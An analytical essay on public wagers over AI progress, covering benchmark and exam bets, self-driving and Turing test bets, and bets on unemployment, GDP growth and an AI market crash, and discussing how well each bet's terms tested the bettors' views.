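| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing earns 25%, and scores were already rising quickly | High averages, but no clear proof for every subject |
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would get there | Possible, but companies kept the figures private |
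| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Probably met in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS, at the first try | Incorrect programs could pass its checks | Unclear, since newer tests had replaced it |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier than he had heard | Met in July 2025 |
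| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at nearly human speed | Still a good test | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | 100,000 miles is not very far | No qualifying figures from Tesla |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline. The skeptics needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose it but that the odds made it worth taking.

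A commenter explained that so few others came forward because the 2030 bet would lock up their money for almost eight years to earn 33%, or less than 4% a year. The commenter added that people who expect AI to kill them before the bet is settled would have no use for the winnings.

Barnett started to doubt his side of the bet within three months, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. He had known the problems mainly from examples on blogs, but when he downloaded the whole set, he found that many were simple enough for an ordinary calculation website to solve. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

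On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnett conceded both bets and paid. He thought any win would probably be on a technicality, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded that December. One of the winners took the money but kept the option of returning it if the other side unexpectedly won after all.

Barnett was right about the technicality. By the first deadline, there was a strong case for only two of the milestones. Systems from OpenAI and Google had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, and OpenAI's o1 model had scored about 95% on a sample of 500 MATH problems in 2024. But the terms excluded models that had trained on the test questions, and the MATH problems had been public for years, so a strict judge might have rejected o1's score. The skeptics, who had already paid out on the 2026 bet, could then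 have won it.

The MMLU milestone might not have won the bet for their opponents. Researchers who rechecked that exam found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so even a perfect virologist might score under 80%. In February 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* market put the chance that the two skeptics would win by 2026 at only 8%.

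### Caplan's own exams

Barnett took the optimist's side in his next bet, against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University with a nearly two-decade winning streak in public bets. Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that he expected AI to be no exception.

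Caplan and Barnett agreed on terms in January 2023, each staking $500. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. He will mark the answers as if a student had written them, and Barnett wins if at least five earn an A or A−. If Barnett considers an exam or grade unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an older one. If Tabarrok has to exclude more than four exams, the bet is cancelled. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

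Three months later a reader gave the same midterm to GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. An A started at 60. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is consistent with an AI having about a 90% chance of an A on each exam, if the results are independent.

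Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had access to the answers he had posted on his blog, but friends who knew the field told him it did not. He then tested it on a midterm that was new to it. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 points, where an A started at 50.

On the first exam, GPT-4 scored 20 out of 20 on two true-or-false questions about what a particular economist had argued. It scored 21 out of 40 on the other four true-or-false questions, which asked it to work something out. For example, it said that licensing car mechanics might not raise their wages, which Caplan considered a failure of basic supply and demand. It scored 32 out of 40 on the two longer questions. Recall helped, but without the two recall questions GPT-4 would still have scored 66%, enough for an A.

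One of those two questions was about the economist Steven Landsburg, and GPT-4 explained his views to Caplan's satisfaction. Landsburg was testing the model himself at about the same time. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (Landsburg 2023) reports that it failed his exam, scoring 4 out of 90 on questions from his second-year course at the University of Rochester. If Barnett had made his bet with Landsburg instead, the skeptic would have looked safe for longer.

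In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the first exam independently and also gave it an A, though not by a huge margin. He was not sure GPT-4 could repeat this on five exams out of six. In February 2025, Caplan's chance of winning was 7% on the prediction market Manifold. The deciding exams are two years away.

### Five pictures and a mathematics medal

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 about image generators. The best systems could draw a raven, a key and a woman in a library, but they tended to put the key in the wrong place. Alexander thought that making the models larger would be enough to fix this, and Vitor doubted it. Alexander wrote five such prompts. To win, he needed an AI to draw at least three of them correctly in every detail by 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, would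 settle any disagreement.

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Someone with access to Google's Imagen had run the prompts for him, using robots in place of people because the system was not allowed to draw humans. Alexander thought three of the five were right. Many of his readers disagreed. The data-labeling company Surge AI had its professional graders look at the pictures, and they agreed with the critics. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

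In July 2025, Alexander announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms, and Branwen agreed. Alexander had been right about the direction of progress but badly wrong about whether the first pictures passed. He graded his own side too generously even though he had written the requirement that every detail be correct, which was about as clear as bettors can make it.

The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depended less on personal judgment. In 2023 Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bet a LessWrong user called Kelvin $500 that no AI would win a gold medal by 2026. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gives the terms, which follow a Metaculus question but drop its condition that the AI be open source. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed to adjudicate.

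Several commenters thought that studying old problems would give a machine an unfair advantage. Others with first-hand experience of the contest, including a former member of the South Korean team, replied that serious contestants work through every past olympiad problem they can find, so a machine that did the same would only be preparing as people do.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. Kelvin should therefore have won, whether "by 2026" means the start or the end of that year. Neither side seems to have announced a payment.

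### Self-driving bets that skeptics won

Skeptics did much better in bets on self-driving cars. In early 2016, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets, all of which he lost. Christiano (2023) writes in *Self-driving car bets* that Waymo's service in Phoenix in 2022 was the first that might have counted.

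The twelve bets were nearly the same, so a single outcome decided all of the skeptics' wins. Christiano had put his chance of winning at 60%. If all twelve bets had been identical, he would have had an expected gain of 2.4 times the stake on one bet and a 40% chance of losing all twelve.

He blames himself for forecasting after only 10 to 20 hours of reading. With the same evidence and more experience, he thinks he would have said 30% to 40%. He underestimated the gap between a car that drives "pretty good" and one that is good enough to sell rides, and he now gives somewhat more weight to skeptical expectations. But he thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Three people who worked on self-driving cars had told him that even odds were crazy, but the outcome of an even-money bet does not show that they were right to be so sure.

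Even this test was open to interpretation. A commenter named eight cities where the company Cruise was operating, had announced a service, or probably planned one. Another replied that a service is not publicly available if it has a long waiting list or runs only at night in half the city. Christiano lost on any reading, but with two or three more cities the outcome would have been in real dispute.

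When a reader offered him the same bet with a deadline of July 2028, he accepted the odds. His middle estimate for ten of the 50 largest cities was about January 2026, a much better forecast than his first. By mid-2026 Waymo listed eleven, though some apparently still had waiting lists.

The journalist Ryan Avent said that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. In 2010, the technology writer Timothy Lee bet him $500 that on her sixteenth birthday, a person without a license would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep and wake up there. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) reprints Lee's terms. The car had to be on general sale or available as a taxi, and nobody could help guide it "either in the car or over the air".

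Avent's daughter was born before that post appeared on 9 November 2010, so her birthday has passed and Lee has evidently won. Waymo has tested its cars in Philadelphia since July 2025, but PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) reports that they still needed a safety driver in October and that the company would not say when this might change.

The result partly supports Lee's reasoning. In the passage National Review quoted, he argued that carmakers would fear lawsuits and that timid regulators would delay approval beyond 2026 even if Avent was right about everything else. Pennsylvania has not yet let Waymo remove its drivers. But Lee also doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars at all before the 2030s, and people in several American cities have been paying for driverless rides for years. He could win the bet while this broader forecast was failing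 because he had chosen a difficult journey.

Lee could defend the forecast with his clause about help over the air, since Waymo's cars sometimes request guidance from remote staff. Brooks raised the same objection about Waymo a year after making his prediction, whereas Lee had included it in his original terms nine years earlier.

### Two open bets that AI could lose on a technicality

The oldest open bet dates from 2002, when Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the winner's charity will receive the total. Their test is much harder than the short chats in most demonstrations. Three judges each question the machine and three people by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must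 place it level with or above at least two of the people.

Forecasters disagree about the odds. In July 2025, a Manifold market gave Ray Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor. Three months later, a Metaculus question that Barnett opened in 2020 put the chance of an AI passing the Turing Test before 2030 at 85%.

Some people may doubt Kurzweil's chances without doubting AI's abilities. In a discussion on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a commenter argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. To pass, a machine must invent a childhood, hide how much it knows, and avoid answering too fast. Programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran Turing tests for years, gained an advantage by imitating human typing errors. The same commenter recalled someone saying that Kapor would break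 the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory on the grounds that the AI was obviously smarter than a person. Either man could avoid such a dispute by conceding early.

The other open bet has a similar problem. In 2022 John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*, suggested a wager to Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if completely autonomous cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030, and the loser pays $10,000 to the winner's charity. Atwood took the other side because he thinks everyone underestimates how hard full autonomy is, but he said he would celebrate if Carmack proved him wrong.

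The cars must meet "level 5", the top grade on an engineering scale, which means they can drive under all conditions apart from natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo's taxis are one level lower because they operate only in areas the company has prepared. The bet applies to the ten most populous US cities, and Waymo already serves some of them. In July 2026 the company said it would add another, San Diego, along with Las Vegas, Denver and Tampa (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*).

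Atwood also explains that a passenger gets in and selects a destination, and the journey then requires "zero human attention or interaction". Waymo passengers already get that on most trips. If Waymo only keeps adding cities, most people in America's largest cities may be able to hail a driverless car by 2030, but Atwood will still win. To win, Carmack needs a car that can also handle a snowstorm on an unmapped road. Atwood names no judge in his post, so the two of them would have to settle any dispute about the remote staff themselves.

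### What passing a test shows

| Skeptic and opponent | Agreed | Stake | Deadline | Who supplied the test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Avent | 2010 | $500 | Birthday in 2026 | Skeptic | Skeptic evidently won |
| About a dozen people, Christiano | From 2016 | Not published | July 2023 | Optimist | Skeptics won |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, two LessWrong users | 2022 | $500 against $500, and $500 against $1,500 | 1 January 2026 and 2030 | Skeptics | Skeptics conceded in 2023 |
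| Vitor, Alexander | 2022 | $100 | 1 June 2025 | Optimist | Skeptic lost |
| Caplan, Barnett | 2023 | $500 a side | 30 January 2029 | Skeptic | Open, and the skeptic expects to lose |
| Vassar, Kelvin | 2023 | $500 | 2026 | Existing contest | Skeptic apparently lost |
| Kapor, Kurzweil | 2002 | $10,000 a side | 2029 | Both | Open |
| Atwood, Carmack | 2022 | $10,000 | 1 January 2030 | Optimist | Open |

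The main advantage of a fixed test is that the loser can see the loss coming and finds it hard to dispute. Barnett conceded almost three years before the first deadline. After one exam result, Caplan admitted that his general rule about technology had failed. By contrast, Marcus and Habryka graded the same seven predictions after the year had ended, and their totals differed by 3.75 points.

The main drawback of a fixed test is that a system can pass it without having the ability people care about. The APPS benchmark, for example, was supposed to measure whether a model can write correct programs, but its checks were weak enough that incorrect programs could pass. Several of Caplan's readers raised a broader version of this objection. One cited studies showing little overlap between what AI systems do in school and the skills they need at work. Another thought AI would become extremely useful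 but hesitated to bet on exams, because passing them has no economic value except to students who want to cheat.

Barnett had held a similar view from the start. He saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and greatly affecting the economy, so he could expect to lose the 2030 bet without thinking AGI was close. After conceding, he said his middle estimate had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for an AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for one that radically transforms human life. He disagreed with a commenter who said that losing so early should have persuaded him of the three-to-seven-year claim he had bet against.

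His position is consistent, but it made the bet a lopsided test of his views. He had argued that AGI could not be imminent while AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve word problems. Failure at these tasks would therefore have been strong evidence that AGI was far off, while success would show only that one obstacle was gone.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided such a test can be. Suppose a skeptic gives a 10% chance that AGI is near. She thinks AI will pass the test with 90% probability if AGI is near and 30% if it is not. A pass raises her estimate to

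(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%,

while a failure lowers it to about 1.6%. If she had known that the test was easy, and that AI would pass with 80% probability even with AGI far away, a pass would have raised her estimate only to 11%. Barnett took the second view of MATH after he had read the problems. The main thing he had learned, he wrote, was how easy the benchmark was, and not how capable language models were at mathematics.

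The obvious reply is that he chose MATH himself. A skeptic who picks a test, sees AI pass it, and then calls it too easy looks just like someone moving the goalposts. This reply is strongest against Caplan, who wrote the exams, marks the answers and had a definite idea of how fast the grades would improve, and he accepted that it was a strong one. It is weaker against Vitor and Vassar, who agreed to tests that other people had designed, though they bet voluntarily.

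The reply and the objection are both partly right in Barnett's case. An opponent pointed out that if the old models could have solved many MATH problems all along, Barnett had underestimated existing AI, which should also have shortened his timelines. Barnett eventually accepted both explanations. He wrote in a Manifold comment that his AI timelines "were simply too long" and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. He had not noticed that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot from existing trends.

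People argued in 2023 about what a gold medal at the olympiad would show, and later events bear on the answer, so this is a rare chance to check the objection itself. Kelvin thought that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, humans would no longer be better at anything fundamental. The former South Korean contestant disagreed. Olympiad problems have solutions that fit on about a page, and contestants know that a solution exists, while a research problem can be arbitrarily long and may be false as stated. Another commenter expected AI to become extremely good at mathematics but remain incompetent at most real-world tasks, as Go programs are.

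The medal turned out to be a good sign of wider mathematical ability. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came only fourteen months after the first gold-level scores. The doubters have a better case outside mathematics. When asked which everyday tasks would remain hard, one commenter in the discussion of Vassar's bet listed emptying an unfamiliar dishwasher, making coffee with an unfamiliar machine, and cleaning a room. Barnett also still defended his dishwashing milestone after he had lost faith in his other six.

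Before the bet began, Vassar asked Kelvin what he would conclude if AI did not even come close to a medal, a precaution the others mostly skipped. Kelvin answered that he would think superintelligence was further away, and that progress depended more on better methods of searching for solutions than on larger models. He also invited people who disagreed with him to say in advance what a gold medal would mean to them.

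## Bets on whether AI will transform the economy

A few skeptics have bet on economic outcomes, because an AI getting an A on Bryan Caplan's midterm does not show whether AI will change the economy. They predict that unemployment, output or revenue will stay within some range, and most of them use a government agency's figures.

Official statistics have some advantages over an exam for settling a bet. Neither bettor writes them, no company can train a model to do well on the unemployment rate, and agencies publish them whether or not anyone has bet on them. The writer Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will remake ordinary life, also likes them because they are hard to redefine. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's complaint that "fuzzy terms like AGI" have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

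Some people who expect much from AI also treat the economy as a fair test. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally Bananas*, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He argues that standard economic models predict almost immediate effects from such a system, larger than anything in human history. If he is right, a normal-looking economy is good evidence that nobody has put such an AGI to work. It is much weaker evidence about a system that can only do office work, or one that few firms have adopted.

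According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett's middle estimate was 10 to 15 years until economic growth passes 5% a year, while a more cautious participant said 30 to 35 years or more.

### deBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000, apparently at even odds, that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. A reader quoted the opening of the offer on Alexander's blog. In it, deBoer says he chose Alexander partly because of his interest in prediction markets, which rest on the idea that people predict better with money at stake.

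The offer defines a "normal" economy by 17 conditions, and deBoer wins only if all of them are true on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reprints the conditions, and a companion market, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, gives a separate probability for each. The table lists them from least to most likely to hold.

| Condition | Chance of holding, on Manifold |
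|---|---|
| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs or more | 71% |
| Output per hour outside farming has grown no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years | 78% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down no more than 45% | 85% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Gross domestic product (GDP), after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
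| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labor force | 87% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Employment in professional and business services is down no more than 35% | 87% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education | 87% |
| The median profit margin of the Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
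| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Median household income has not fallen more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| The median wage in computer and mathematical jobs is down no more than 60% after inflation | 92% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |

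Most of these look very safe, but deBoer loses if even one fails. If each condition were 97% likely to hold and they were all independent, the chance of all 17 holding would be

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60%.

That is close to the 61% chance that Manifold traders gave deBoer early in 2026. Kling independently put it at about 60%.

The conditions are not independent, however. A depression would raise unemployment, shrink GDP and lower share prices, so failures will tend to happen together. This helps deBoer, because he loses the same $5,000 whether one condition fails or ten do. Suppose each of the 17 conditions had a 3% chance of failing. He would win 97% of the time if they always failed together, but only 49% of the time (1 − 17 × 0.03) if no two ever did.

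Multiplied together as if the conditions were independent, the separate prices on Manifold give deBoer only an 8% chance of winning. Traders put his overall chance at 61%, close to the maximum possible of 71%, which is the price of the condition least likely to hold. Either traders think most of the failures would happen together, or they have set the separate prices too low, and probably both are true. Manifold uses play money, and few traders will tie it up for three years to move a price from 92% to 99%.

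### The condition most likely to fail

The weakest condition is the one about occupational categories. It refers to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) categories but does not say which level. A commenter on Kling's post noted that the BLS has 23 major groups, the smallest of which, farming, has about a million workers. Each major group contains many narrower occupations. One Manifold trader pointed to interpreters and translators, whom AI already threatens, and argued that the BLS manual uses "category" to mean these narrower occupations.

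The two readings give very different odds. Suppose there are 800 narrow occupations and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs within three years, for any reason. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 55%. With only the 23 major groups and the same risk for each, it is about 2%. A reader of deBoer's newsletter asked the right question, which was how often in the past one of the many categories had halved within three years, but nobody in the discussion knew. Another reader suggested ignoring categories with fewer than a million jobs.

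Kling thought deBoer might have been "rash" to include this condition, since deBoer could lose if a tiny occupation shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. *zeshen's shortform* sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. One trader estimated that each of the other sixteen had at most a one in a thousand chance of failing. If so, there is at least a 98% chance that all sixteen hold, and the bet depends almost entirely on what "category" means.

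The limit on productivity, the next weakest, is a better test because AI that did much of people's work would raise output per hour. A 20% rise in three years would take growth of about 6.3% a year. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, puts productivity growth at 2.7% for 2025 and an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Growth would have to more than double from the 2025 rate, which was already unusually high.

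### Setting the thresholds

Many readers thought deBoer's limit of 18% unemployment was far too generous to him. Unemployment could reach 17%, with some 20 million more Americans out of work, without breaking that limit. GDP could grow by more than 10% a year for three years without passing his limit of 35%. One Manifold trader refused to bet because growth just short of deBoer's limits would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, yet deBoer would still win the money.

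In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer gave two reasons for the high figure. He was answering people who had said AI would soon put enormous numbers of people out of work, and unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to choose limits that an ordinary catastrophe would not break.

A much lower limit has the opposite problem, because a skeptic could lose even if AI had no effect on jobs. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) bet that US unemployment would average less than 8% in 2027, but an ordinary deep recession could push it above that. Grilo risks $2,000 to win $1,000, so the bet breaks even if the chance of losing is one in three. One commenter took Grilo's side, arguing that AI would have to eliminate jobs faster than people could find new ones, during a boom that AI itself was creating.

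Another commenter suggested excluding catastrophes that AI did not mostly cause. But then the bettors, or a judge, would have to decide what caused a recession, and deBoer had chosen official statistics to avoid that kind of argument.

The payment date, 14 February 2029, also comes too early for some of the data. Unemployment figures come out within weeks, but figures on the distribution of income and wealth can take a year or more. The two men would have to use old data for several conditions or wait.

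### Alexander's reply

Alexander did not accept the three-year terms. He replied that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s", and that effects this large might take a few more years (Precariat Musings, 2026, *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*). He offered to make the same bet for 2036. The interview summary, dated 18 February, describes the bet as unsettled, and the two men do not seem to have agreed on terms since.

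In the interview, deBoer called the counteroffer a motte-and-bailey, which means retreating from a bold claim to a safer one when challenged. The charge would be fair against Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, if he turned down the same bet. He predicted that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, well before the bet's three-year deadline.

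The charge is weaker against Alexander. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, but in his June 2026 post *My AI Opinions* he points to statements from the time in which he gave only about a 20% chance of things moving that fast. In the post, he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He also allows for a "diffusion gap" before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

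By those figures, a large upheaval by February 2029 is unlikely, and Alexander was right to refuse an even-money bet on one. If Manifold's price was fair, he would have lost $1,100 on average by accepting (0.61 × $5,000 − 0.39 × $5,000).

His counteroffer would need new limits on GDP and share prices to be a fair bet for 2036, which neither man seems to have mentioned. The current limits are measured from February 2026, so they are much easier to exceed over ten years. GDP would pass its 35% limit by 2036 if it grew by just 3.1% a year, and the S&P 500 would pass its limit at 12.5% a year. A decade of 3.1% GDP growth would be good, but it would hardly show that AGI had arrived.

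### $300,000 on explosive growth

A simpler and much larger bet followed in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that the US economy would not grow explosively by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. The two sides negotiated the terms publicly on X, and Moll (2026) sets them out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

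The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000, or 4 to 1, so the break-even probability is 20%. Ho's total stake of $200,000 across his two bets is ten times what Miles Brundage risks in his bet with Gary Marcus.

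The wording avoids several of the problems in deBoer's offer. Growth counts only from the previous peak, meaning the highest quarter on record up to one year before, which rules out a rebound like the one after the pandemic. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18%, but the fast-growth side would get no credit.

Another clause defines "per person" as per human being, even if statisticians someday count AI systems as part of the population. Without it, a country with a billion AI workers might look poor. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. The fast-growth side can collect as soon as the figures show a qualifying quarter, but the other side must wait until early 2034, when the data for the last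 quarter of 2033 come out. The payments rise with inflation, but nobody has set money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

Growth of 15% would be extraordinary, but a reader of deBoer's newsletter cites growth of 18.9% in total US output in 1942, when the country was mobilizing for war. The reader also reports betting with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that growth would not average more than 20% a year over any five-year period ending by 2030. At that rate the economy would become two and a half times as large in five years, so a skeptic could win the bet even if the US had its fastest five years of growth ever. Moll and Ho, by contrast, would lose if a single quarter qualified.

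Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet as a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll. Alexander expects AI to transform everything, but his most likely scenario also favors Moll, because in it GDP goes "vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s, several years too late for MacAskill to win.

The 20% figure may understate how likely both sides think explosive growth is, because money is worth less to people who have become much richer. Suppose that a dollar in the fast-growth world is worth only a fraction *u* of a dollar in the normal one. The break-even probability then becomes

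1 / (1 + 4*u*).

The break-even probability of explosive growth is 20% when *u* is 1 and 33% when *u* is one half. At one half, Albanie and Cohen would need to be more confident than the odds suggest, while Moll and Ho could think explosive growth 30% likely and still be right to bet against it. MacAskill's case is different because Moll would give his $40,000 winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. It is unclear whether that money would be unusually valuable by then or too late to matter.

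### Feast or famine by 2044

Caplan has also bet on output, but on much looser terms, against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

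Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, it is plausible that the world's real output was at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The break-even probability is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. To quadruple in twenty years, output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier twenty-year period.

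Caplan and Karnofsky, unlike deBoer, decided not to rely on official figures, because statisticians might miss some of what AI produces. They will instead ask what output "conceptually" was. Karnofsky gave the example of AI systems that build huge amounts of things in outer space for their own purposes. Nobody would buy or sell the results, so official GDP might leave them out, but Caplan has promised to count them.

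Official output figures cover mostly what people pay for, and statisticians struggle to value a new service that is free or improves quickly. If AI gave everyone an excellent free doctor, people would be much better off, but measured output might rise very little. A bettor who expects changes like this should not want those figures to settle the bet.

Because the terms are flexible, someone has to judge the outcome, and that person is Caplan. He remarks that this makes him the judge in his own case and that he is humbled by Karnofsky's trust. The word "plausible" gives Karnofsky some protection, since Caplan only has to admit that output might have quadrupled. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, no money will be owed, but a backup judge will still name a winner.

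Karnofsky would also win if a disaster unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war, halved world output. He might have trouble collecting in that case, so in practice most of the value of his side comes from the chance of an economic boom.

### A crash measured by revenue

The bets so far are about whether AI will change the economy too much. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus on whether the AI industry would collapse by the end of 2026. Marcus, a market trader and forecaster (not Gary Marcus), bet against a crash. He wins $5,000 if there is no crash and pays Remmelt $25,000 if there is one, so he breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is one in six.

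Under the bet's terms, a crash means that at least two of three companies fall below a revenue threshold. The bet is not formally over, but the trader is almost certain to win. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) gives Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) gives Nvidia's total quarterly revenue, about 93% of which came from data centers.

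Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, which leaves roughly $32 billion for OpenAI.

| Company | Counts toward a crash if | Latest revenue | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion | Roughly $32 billion a year, as of July 2026 | About 20 times |
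| Anthropic | Revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone | More than 42 times |
| Nvidia | Data center revenue in any quarter is below $8.5 billion | About $108 billion in the quarter reported in November | Nearly 13 times |

Anthropic can no longer miss its threshold in either year, because it earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Remmelt would therefore need both other companies to miss theirs, which for Nvidia would mean losing 92% of its data center sales in a single quarter.

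When they made the bet, Remmelt thought he had about a one-in-four chance of winning, which made it worth $2,500 to him on average. He later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant he would lose $1,250 on average, but he stuck to the bet. The trader gave him a 4% chance, mostly because one of the companies might collapse from fraud or internal turmoil.

Remmelt's loss is weak evidence against his view because the bet's criteria never fitted it very well. He thought AI companies were spending too much on data centers to sell products that were becoming interchangeable, and that a crash was likely by 2029. He expected investors to pull out first, while customers might mostly keep paying, so he had proposed measuring venture capital deals and Anthropic's valuation. The trader objected that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could move those figures. They settled on revenue,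 which would collapse only if both companies and customers abandoned AI.

The two measures diverged in November 2026. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply by the middle of the month, yet its revenue had doubled in a year. Even if AI shares kept falling for the rest of December and everyone called it a crash, Remmelt would still owe $5,000. The bet's deadline was also three years before the date by which he thought a crash was likely. Similarly, Alexander would have been betting on 2029 while expecting the upheaval in the 2030s.

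### A new goalpost or a separate claim?

An optimist could see all these bets as a retreat. Skeptics used to say that machines could not write a good exam answer or prove a hard theorem. Now that machines can do both, skeptics ask why GDP has not moved. Large economic changes usually take years, so nothing AI does would count as a refutation for a long time.

The complaint is partly fair to deBoer. Precariat Musings places him among those who regard AI as a "glorified stochastic parrot", a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. That is a claim about ability, and the unemployment rate in 2029 is a poor test of it. If he won his bet and took this as proof that language models cannot reason, he would be using an economic result to avoid the question of what they can do.

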